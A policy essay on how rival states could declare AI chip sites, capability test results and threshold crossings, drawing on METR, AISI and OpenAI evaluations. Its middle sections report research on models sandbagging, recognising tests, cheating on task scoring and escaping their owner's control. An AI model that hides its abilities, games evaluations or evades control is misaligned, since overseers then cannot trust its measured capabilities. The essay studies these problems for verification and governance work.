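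Military sites are harder to deal with. Harack and colleagues advise states to build AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that an inspector who visits one doesn't also see new weapons. Scher and colleagues go further and suggest that states avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, although they concede this would be inconvenient. For armed forces, Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in containers, which inspectors could verify and monitor but the owner could move to undisclosed places. Belmark would then know that the chips existed and roughly what they were, but not where.

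Companies and governments have secrets to protect. A Chinese entry that listed exact numbers of each type of Nvidia chip might give American officials evidence of smuggling. Indirect verification could limit how much is revealed. China's own regulator would inspect the sites, and foreigners would check only that it did so properly. Harack and colleagues expect inspected states to prefer this arrangement and their rivals to find it less reliable.

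States could accompany the list with a promise not to attack the sites on it. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every 1 January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the installations covered. The exchange has continued through several crises. For AI, the promise would have to cover sabotage and network intrusion as well as bombs, and it would be hard to enforce because states can often deny responsibility for an intrusion. But it would give Arvon a reason to declare all its sites, since the promise would not protect a data centre left off the list.

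## Declaring the results of capability tests

A site list shows Belmark where Arvon's chips are and roughly how many it has, but Belmark mostly fears what the models on those chips can do. Test results come closest to addressing that fear. However, a score depends heavily on the testers' methods, and a reader who doesn't know those methods can misjudge a model by a factor of twenty or more.

### What a reader needs to know

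Suppose Arvon declares that its best model solves 12% of network-intrusion tasks. Belmark can do very little with this. In a usable entry, Arvon would state that the version of 4 January solved 12 of 100 unpublished tasks, with one attempt at each, a code terminal, a web browser and a limit of two million tokens per task. It would add that three engineers spent two weeks improving the model's instructions without training it further, switched the safeguards off and counted only complete break-ins.

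| Item | What to declare | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Date, and a cryptographic commitment to the weights | Belmark applies the score to a later, stronger version |
| Task set | Number and kind of tasks, and whether anyone has published them | The model may have seen the answers in training |
| Scaffolding | Tools, memory and control software | Scores differ with the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3 |
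| Elicitation effort | Staff time, extra training, token limit | A weak attempt passes for a weak model |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, including partial success and cheating | The same runs give very different scores |
| Safeguards | On or off | A refusal passes for an inability |
| Number of runs | Attempts per task, with every result | Luck passes for skill, or the reverse |

The version of a model matters even when its name stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, and the newer one did twice as well on one test. Arvon could tie its result to one exact set of weights, without handing them over, by using a commitment, the short string computed from a file that Harack and colleagues want to use in neutral data centres. Any extra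 training would change the string, but Belmark couldn't tell from the new string how much the model had changed.

Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A score with safeguards on shows roughly what a member of the public could get out of the model. The state that owns the weights, or anyone who steals them, can remove the safeguards, so Belmark needs the score with safeguards off. AISI's testers explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

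A reader should also know who ran the test and who could block publication of the results. METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well AI systems do long tasks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement. METR disclosed at the start of its published account that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. If a company can require an independent tester in its own country to get approval before publishing, a rival government should assume that Arvon's officials have at least as much control over what Arvon's testers publish.

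### Why a test shows a minimum

Breaking into a test network shows that a model is able to do it. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have written poor instructions, left out a necessary tool or stopped the run too early. Someone who tries harder next month may succeed with the same weights. So, apart from luck and cheating, a score is a minimum for what the model can do on those tasks, and no test can establish the maximum.

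A state that wants to reassure a rival needs to show low scores, but these are weaker evidence than high ones. Suppose Belmark thinks there is a 20% chance that Arvon has a model capable of serious attacks. Suppose 90% of states without such a model would declare a low score, and so would 60% of states that have one, because they tested it carelessly or wanted to hide it. Then a low score reduces Belmark's estimate only from 20% to about 14%.

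A high score is more believable than a low one, but it alarms other states. It also isn't fully reliable, since a state that wants to look strong can train its model on the test tasks. A model that succeeds on a test may also fail against a real network whose defenders notice the intrusion and respond.

Testers can't prove that a model is unable to do something, but they can strengthen the case by training it on similar tasks, removing its safeguards, giving it generous time and tools, and doing part of the work for it. If a model still fails an attack after an expert has completed the first twenty steps, that is much better evidence than if it fails when starting from scratch. Testers can then add a margin for improvements that others will find later. Epoch AI's survey of techniques applied after training suggests that this margin should be large. Even so, Arvon's claim would cover only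 one version of the model and the methods known on the day of the test.

### One model with three time horizons

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, not the time the model runs. METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths, fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

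In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs the model cheated, meaning it passed in a way the task didn't allow. METR (2026) published three estimates from the same data.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
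| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

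The model's rank also changes with the rule. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. If Sol belonged to Arvon, Arvon's government could truthfully declare 11.3 hours, using a respected independent tester's standard method, and Belmark could truthfully accuse it of understating the figure more than twentyfold.

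The right rule depends on what Belmark fears. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer deciding how much work to give the model. A rival worried about network attacks might care more about a model that finds forbidden routes to its goal, since intrusion consists largely of finding such routes. But a trick that fools a scoring program may be useless against a power grid, so counting every cheat as a success probably overstates the danger.

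The two governments should therefore agree on the scoring rule before anyone runs the test. If they don't, a declaration should give the result under each rule, with the intervals. If Arvon declared only "11 hours", Belmark would have no reason to suspect such a wide range.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a model must complete a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. It reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. ARY News reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that about a month after the model's launch, AISI tested a newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

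If Arvon declared these two results a month apart, Belmark might conclude that the model had become twice as good, but ten attempts are too few to establish that. If the older version's true success rate were 7%, it would succeed three or more times in only about one of every forty such tests. If its true rate were 65%, three or fewer successes would be about as rare. The 95% interval for three successes in ten is therefore roughly 7–65%. For six successes in ten, it is 26–88%, so the two ranges overlap for most of their length.

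Overlapping intervals don't prove that the versions are equally good. But if they were, luck alone would give the newer one at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time, which is too often to rule luck out. However, the newer version also completed a second AISI simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. Together, the results make a real improvement likely, though they don't show how large it was.

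More runs would settle the question. With 50 attempts at each and the same success rates (15 and 30 successes), the intervals would be about 18–45% and 45–74%, which just separate. AISI's chart of progress on the simulation, reproduced by The Decoder, extends to 100 million tokens. Fifty attempts of that length would use five billion tokens for a single line of a declaration. Arvon's invented test used fewer tokens because its 100 tasks were short. Its 12 successes give an interval of 6–20% and the altered copy's 51 give 41–61%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

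Counting completed steps instead of completed attacks would give more information from the same ten attempts. The older Mythos version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, which suggests that it often gets most of the way. A small improvement per step can also double the share of attacks completed. If every step had the same chance of success, a model that finishes 30% of attacks would succeed at about 96.3% of steps, and one that finishes 60% would succeed at about 98.4%. The real steps aren't equally hard, so these figures are only illustrative.

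Belmark also shouldn't be very reassured by a success rate of 30%, because an attacker can usually try again. Ten independent attempts at that rate would include at least one success 97% of the time. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, the chance would be about 50%.

### Models that recognise a test or hold back

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave several models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing.

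A model that recognises a test of skill may still do its best, so recognition doesn't necessarily spoil the result. Recognition matters more when testers want to know what a model chooses to do, for instance whether it would leave a simulated network on its own initiative if it found a way out. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. A government that fears agents escaping their owner's control, as happened in the Hugging Face attack, should therefore give declared behaviour tests less weight than declared skill tests.

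Skill tests also fail if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research let models read documents implying that they would lose their arithmetic skills if they scored too well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%, although nobody had told it to fail. The experiment was artificial, and the models found the documents very easily, but it shows that a model can score low on purpose when it has a reason to.

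In an exchange between rivals, the state is the more likely source of a misleadingly low score. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while answering general questions normally. They also trained models to hide a skill unless the user supplied a password. Arvon could do the same before a visiting tester arrived, and its model would seem competent and harmless.

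Detecting a model that hides its abilities is hard but perhaps not hopeless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, organised by AISI, in which one team built such models and another could not reliably identify them. Training a model on a single correct demonstration of the task worked better and consistently brought out the hidden ability. But this training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, which would lead to false accusations. The method also requires a tester who can retrain the model, and Arvon is unlikely to let Belmark's staff do that, except perhaps in a neutral data centre.

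### When models outgrow the test

Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. According to The Decoder, AISI's test environment is no longer hard enough to measure further progress by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Once several models score near 100% on a test, their scores no longer show which is stronger. If Arvon declares ten successes in ten attempts at an attack, Belmark can conclude that the true success rate on that attack is probably above 69%, but it learns nothing about harder attacks. If a test is too hard, models can improve a lot over a year while all still scoring zero, until one suddenly succeeds. Zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%.

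A yearly declaration would therefore need new tasks almost every year, including some that no current model can do. Harder tasks take longer to write and to run. A test of skills that take a person 20 hours was a useful measure of frontier models for about a month, and the next test may need to cover weeks of human work. The parties would also have to keep some old tasks so they could compare scores from year to year.

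### What results and tasks teach a rival

Sharing the tasks makes a score easier to interpret but easier to fake. If Belmark gives Arvon its 100 intrusion tasks, Arvon can train its AI on them. Zhu's work on a capability scale suggested that accidental leaks may already distort scores.

The tasks may be dangerous in themselves. An intrusion test that resembles real networks contains working examples of how to attack them, and a good set of questions about biological weapons is nearly a list of what someone would need to learn to make them. Tasks also reveal what the tester is worried about. If half of Belmark's tasks involve one brand of industrial controller, Arvon will guess that Belmark's power stations use it.

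Results can help a rival too. Belmark learns from a score of 51 in 100 that the ability is within reach and perhaps worth pursuing. Arvon's scaffolding and elicitation methods are even more valuable, because a rival who learned of a change like the one OpenAI made to two settings for ARC-AGI-3 could apply it to its own models the same day. So Arvon has most reason to withhold the details that Belmark most needs to interpret the score.

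Arvon could limit the damage by describing the scaffolding by type without supplying the code, or by reporting a band, such as 40–60%, instead of the exact score. The testers could publish a cryptographic commitment to the task files before the test and release the files a year later, once they have replaced them. Belmark could then confirm that Arvon hadn't swapped in easier tasks after a bad result. For tasks that would still be dangerous to release after a year, the testers could release a harmless sample.

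### Scores, methods or joint tests

Governments can exchange test scores, exchange the methods behind them, or test models together.

| Exchange | What Belmark learns | How Arvon could mislead | What Arvon gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | A minimum for the tested models | Test weakly, hide a skill, leave out the best model | Its position relative to Belmark |
| Methods | How to interpret any later scores | Share old methods and keep better ones | Ways to get more from a model |
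| Joint tests | A minimum that Belmark helped to measure | Hide a skill, bring a weaker model | Access to a model, and some of its tasks |

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. The tool closest to an exchange of scores is the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, under which states volunteer information beyond what their agreements require, such as extra trade data. They can also report quarterly or monthly where formal reports are yearly. Krawec suggests that AI developers could similarly volunteer the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. She rates the idea as moderately feasible. Companies already publish reports called system cards on their new models, but they would have to agree to publish more.

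The IAEA's scheme works partly because the agency checks states' reports against its own inspections and public information. A state often has no independent way to check a rival's test scores unless it can get hold of the model. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they lagged behind American ones. It needed no permission because DeepSeek publishes its weights. China can't do the same with the best American models, whose owners keep the weights secret. An exchange of scores would therefore give Beijing more new information than Washington, at least about commercial models. Neither government could check scores for models that the other keeps for its own armed forces.

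Exchanging test methods is easier than exchanging results because it doesn't reveal how capable any state's AI is. Inspect, the software AISI uses to run its tests, has been public since 2024, so anyone can use it.

A joint test can be much more reassuring than a test a state runs alone. In the earlier example, 60% of states with a dangerous model would still declare a low score. If joint testing cut this to 15%, a low score would reduce Belmark's estimate of the chance that Arvon has a dangerous model from 20% to 4%. These figures are invented, and the gain depends on Arvon bringing its best model, which Belmark can't confirm.

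An intermediate step has a precedent in nuclear testing. In the 1980s, American officials suspected that Soviet underground tests exceeded an agreed limit of 150 kilotons, but the two sides disagreed about how to calculate an explosion's size from its tremors. In August and September 1988, each let the other's scientists measure a test on its territory, one in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. The results helped them agree on ways to check the limit, and the 1974 treaty that set it came into force in 1990.

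Arvon and Belmark could calibrate their AI tests by each testing the same open-weight model on the same tasks with its own methods. If Arvon's testers got a score of 30 and Belmark's got 45, both would learn that Arvon's testers get less out of the model, and Belmark could allow for this when Arvon declared a score for a secret model. The correction would be rough, because a gap on one model may not hold for another, and Arvon could make a weak effort on purpose. Still, neither side would have to reveal anything about its best models to do the calibration.

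### What the safety institutes found together

Friendly governments have already tried joint testing. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, launched an international network of national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models. China was not a member. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

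For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented facts that weren't in a text it was given. They found that small differences in method, and in how testers had optimised the model, could affect the results. Rivals testing secret models should expect more trouble, since even three close partners testing one public model had to work out why their results differed.

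In the second exercise, institutes tested two open-weight models, one from the French company Mistral and one from Google, in ten languages. The safeguards generally held up somewhat less well in other languages than in English. A state that tests only in its own language may therefore declare results that miss weaknesses a foreign user would find. The testers also found that they couldn't rely on AI models to grade the answers unless people checked the grades.

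The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents on tasks involving leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on the models' scores. They found it useful to study what an agent did at each step as well as whether it succeeded, which would also help testers spot cheating like GPT-5.6 Sol's. A rival would need full records of the runs to study those steps, and the records would show the agent's scaffolding in use.

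The network's exercises have therefore mostly improved testing methods, and are only limited evidence that governments can reassure each other by testing jointly. The participants trusted one another and had little to hide, since the models they tested were openly available. The closest thing to a joint test of a sensitive model came in late 2024, when the American and British institutes examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. But both governments were examining companies' products, and neither was checking the other.

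### The American and Chinese plan to share testing practices

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange testing practices, an exchange that would cover methods but not scores or joint tests. He announced it on 10 November 2026 in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he presented it as part of managing risks while the two countries continued to compete.

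The plan came from the American side. The Chinese summary of the September agreement, published by Xinhua, did not mention testing. But there is interest in China. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". The report appeared under the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and its contributors include people from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The report does not cover military uses of AI, which are much of what rival governments fear.

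Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern advanced AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation and on verification, so many governments would struggle to produce a readable test result even if they wanted to declare one.

Nine days after Bessent's speech, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they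 would apply.

Bessent was more specific the same day, saying that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included this agreement. None of these accounts mentions an exchange of testing practices. The next opportunity for such an exchange was the dialogue round set for 27 November. UDN reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first round.

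Bessent also said on 20 November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that holds this view will be reluctant to give Beijing its best methods for drawing out a model's hacking skills. It could more safely share rules for reporting a test, such as how many runs to make and how to score cheating, because these help a reader interpret the results without improving anyone's model.

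## Declaring that a threshold has been crossed

A declaration can also give a category instead of a quantity. Arvon would tell Belmark only whether it has an AI model that crosses an agreed threshold, such as being able to break into well-defended networks without human help. International law already has a category like this, the nuclear-weapon state.

### Nuclear status as a yes or no

Article IX of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Every other member gives up the right to acquire them and accepts IAEA inspections.

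The definition is easy to apply because an explosion is a single event with a date, and instruments in other countries can record it. Diplomats didn't have to count warheads or agree on how to compare one bomb with another. In 1968 the United States had tens of thousands of warheads and China had a few dozen, but both have the same status under the definition.

A reader can learn very little about the present from that status. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, yet it could join the treaty only as a state without nuclear weapons. South Africa secretly built six bombs but had dismantled them by the time it joined in 1991.

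An AI category would have to describe what a state has now, since that is what its rival fears. Using a cut-off date instead would also divide states permanently. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only countries with approved safety rules should be allowed to import the most advanced chips. He expects critics to object, as they do to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that this divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. A declaration that restricts no state avoids most of this objection.

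If Arvon and Belmark declare only whether they have crossed a threshold, they have to define the threshold but don't need a unit of account. They therefore don't have to agree on conversion rates between chips. Arvon doesn't reveal the size of its stock or the scaffolding it uses. Copying a model doesn't change the declaration, because a thousand copies are above the threshold if one is. But if Belmark steals that model, it has crossed the threshold too, without training anything, so the wording has to cover every model a state holds, however the state got it.

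### Lines drawn in training compute

Training compute is the simplest threshold to define. Belfield explains that governments would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but they often learn about these only after a developer has trained or even released a model. But a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts.

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example in law. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the Act presumes that the model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The Act's preamble counts the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating training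 data, which settles one of the ambiguities that two states would otherwise face.

But these notices go from a company to its regulator, and the Act exempts AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which is the AI a rival state worries about most. A 2023 US executive order required reports on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

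Proposals for AI treaties vary even more than the laws do. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits on training. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets the limit at 10<sup>25</sup>, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set it at 10<sup>27</sup>. The last column of this table shows how many H100s a developer would need to reach each limit in 100 days, if the chips ran at a third of their top speed.

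| Line (FLOP) | What happens above it | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | Approval and monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | about 4 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban (Scher and colleagues) | about 350 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | Notification (EU); ban (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*); licence (*A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human*) | about 3,500 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | Report to the government (American order of 2023, since revoked) | about 35,000 |
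| 10<sup>27</sup> | Ban (*A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human*) | about 350,000 |

The proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand because the danger point is unknown. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous abilities, so they chose a low limit. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times that limit to train. Scher and colleagues would forbid new runs of that size, but a state that had done nothing larger could truthfully tell its rival that it had not crossed the European threshold. Any fixed threshold also restricts less each year as algorithms improve.

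A limit on total compute can miss a small but important run. Suppose Arvon used 1,000 H100s for its ten days of extra training on network intrusion. At a third of full speed, they would perform about 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, only 3% of the European threshold. Scher and colleagues partly address this with a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on post-training, which Arvon would have exceeded almost threefold. *A Narrow Path* would instead require a licence for any change that makes a model more capable, whatever compute it takes. That rule is closer to what a rival fears, but it requires someone to measure capability.

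### OpenAI's cyber labels in 2026

Companies already announce when their models cross capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

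OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High in cybersecurity, but the *GPT‑5.2‑Codex System Card* states that OpenAI expected models to reach that level soon. In February 2026, OpenAI applied the label to its next coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the level but applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

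In August the same thing happened one level up. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

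On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into Astra's training data. It therefore wrote another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

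The February label meant that the model might be dangerous, while the September label recorded a finding. A foreign ministry that kept only the words "High" and "Critical" would lose this distinction.

Two of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with only basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated CB-1 as crossed but not CB-2. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

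If Arvon's developer made the same finding and Arvon declared only that no model had crossed the upper line, Belmark would miss the warning about well-resourced attackers. That warning would be relevant to Belmark because a hostile state is about as well resourced as an attacker can be. The developer's reasons for its finding can matter more to a rival than whether the model crossed the line.

### Who draws the line

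Each developer chooses its own thresholds and decides when its models have crossed them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the framework. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also oversees the company's safety decisions. Neither body answers to the US government or a foreign one.

A developer can also change the threshold itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework just after Astra had come close to Critical. The new version may well be stricter, since the company had added monitoring that Constantin says adds about 20% in compute overhead. But a rival could not assume that "Critical" would mean the same thing next year as it does this year. Overhead like this also gives a developer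 a reason to find that its model falls just short of the threshold.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of governments planned to identify thresholds for severe AI risk together, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. That summit, held in February 2025, produced none.

Precautionary labels put the more careful state at a disadvantage, even if both states use the same definition. Suppose Arvon and Belmark have ten models each, and on the evidence each model has a 30% chance of being above the line. Arvon declares every model it can't rule out, so it announces ten crossings. Belmark waits for proof and announces none. Each probably has about three models above the line, but Arvon looks far more dangerous. The same caution makes sense for a company deciding on safeguards, because unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than a disaster.

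A developer can avoid finding a crossing by not testing for one. OpenAI learned that Astra was Critical only because it wrote a new test and paid experts to attack real products. If it had stopped at the standard test, it could have blamed the perfect score on leaked answers. A government that doesn't want to declare a crossing could quietly discourage testing and then truthfully report that it knows of none. The European presumption suggests requiring states to test any model that has used enough compute, or to admit that they haven't tested it.

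### Models that never leave the laboratory

Many safety rules take effect at release, but a state can use a model against its rivals without releasing it. OpenAI's "High" capability level mainly restricts release, so a rule like this would never apply to an armed service that trained a model at that level for its own use.

OpenAI has moved towards covering the stages before release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the attack on Hugging Face, described growing risks from developing and testing models internally. Since then OpenAI has set separate safeguards for research, staff use and public use, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also held back a finished successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The United States could leave this model out of a declaration under a rule that counted only released models.

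OpenAI made its August announcement while Astra was still in development, which shows that earlier notice is possible. Arvon could declare a crossing when it first has evidence of one, whatever it plans to do with the model.

States also have to decide what to declare after they have crossed the highest threshold. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's statement that the model had helped to write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. GPT-6 Cyber has the same "Critical" label that Astra had two months earlier, so a rival who saw only the labels would not know whether anything had changed.

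### Does an announced crossing calm a rival?

Bessent argued for calm when he defended the AI dialogue with China, calling it very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). A government that doesn't know whether its rival has crossed a threshold may plan as if the rival has. A declaration can also explain changes the rival would see anyway, such as a sudden tightening of security at a laboratory.

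Accidents are another reason to announce a crossing. The Straits Times quoted a researcher, Christopher LaRoche, who thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by its AI agents was not a deliberate attack. If Arvon had declared in January that it was testing a model capable of such intrusions, its claim in March that one was an accident would be easier to believe. But the declaration would not prove the claim, and Belmark would also know whom to blame.

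A state's declaration that it has crossed a threshold is more convincing if the state also gives something up. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer. A state that did the same would lose time against its rivals, so a state that was only pretending to be careful would be reluctant to do it. But a rival might use the pause to catch up.

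The case against announcing is that it shows a rival the ability is within reach. The Soviet Union did not announce its first nuclear test in August 1949, but American aircraft detected the fallout, and President Truman told the public in September. By the end of January 1950 he had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, spurred by the test itself. A rival can detect a nuclear test and will react to it with or without an announcement. A new AI model leaves no fallout to detect, so announcing it may start the rival's response.

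The American and Chinese governments already talk like competitors. War on the Rocks quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan as calling on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The Straits Times reported Kyle Chan's view that Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more room to approve talks with China. If Chan is right, China could take away that room by announcing that it had crossed a threshold before any American company did. Declaring that a threshold has not been crossed can be risky too, because a rival learns that it still has time to get there first.

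As with a declared chip total, the effect probably depends on what the rival already believed. If Belmark thought there was a 90% chance that Arvon had crossed the threshold, a "yes" hardly changes Belmark's plans and gives it some information about safeguards. If Belmark thought the chance was 20%, it learns that it is behind, and a race becomes much more likely. Arvon should therefore expect Belmark to react best to news it has mostly guessed.

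There is little direct evidence from AI. The nearest case is OpenAI's declaration about Astra on 1 September. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up their AI dialogue. The declaration evidently didn't prevent that agreement, but this only weakly supports the calming argument, because the declaration came from a company with products to sell, not from Washington telling Beijing about a secret military model.

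### A threshold that two states could declare

The draft below adapts OpenAI's Critical level for network attacks, because both governments have discussed the intrusion threat and the evidence is fairly concrete. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Item | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Definition | A model has crossed if, given only a general goal and no further human help, it takes control of at least three of ten agreed, fully updated systems through previously unreported flaws |
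| Scope | Every model that the state, its armed forces or its companies hold or run, released or not, including models trained by others |
| Duty to test | Within 30 days of a training run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or of extra training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| Answers | Crossed; cannot rule out; not crossed in testing; not tested |
| Evidence | A cryptographic commitment to the weights, attempts and successes on each system, token limit, staff time, safeguards off, and commitments to the files that record each attack |
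| Timing | Within 14 days of a change in the answer, and every three months in any case |
| Signatures | The developer, the national testing body and a minister with authority over military models |

"Three of ten" replaces "many" in OpenAI's definition, because two governments could read "many" very differently. The ten systems might include the main web browsers, phone and computer operating systems, and the routers that direct internet traffic. Both states would use the same list and replace any item that became obsolete.

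The four answers separate precaution from fact, so Belmark could see that one Arvon model had crossed the threshold and that Arvon was unsure about another. "Not tested" is allowed because it would be embarrassing to give that answer repeatedly. Reports are due every three months so that Belmark never has to guess whether silence means "no".

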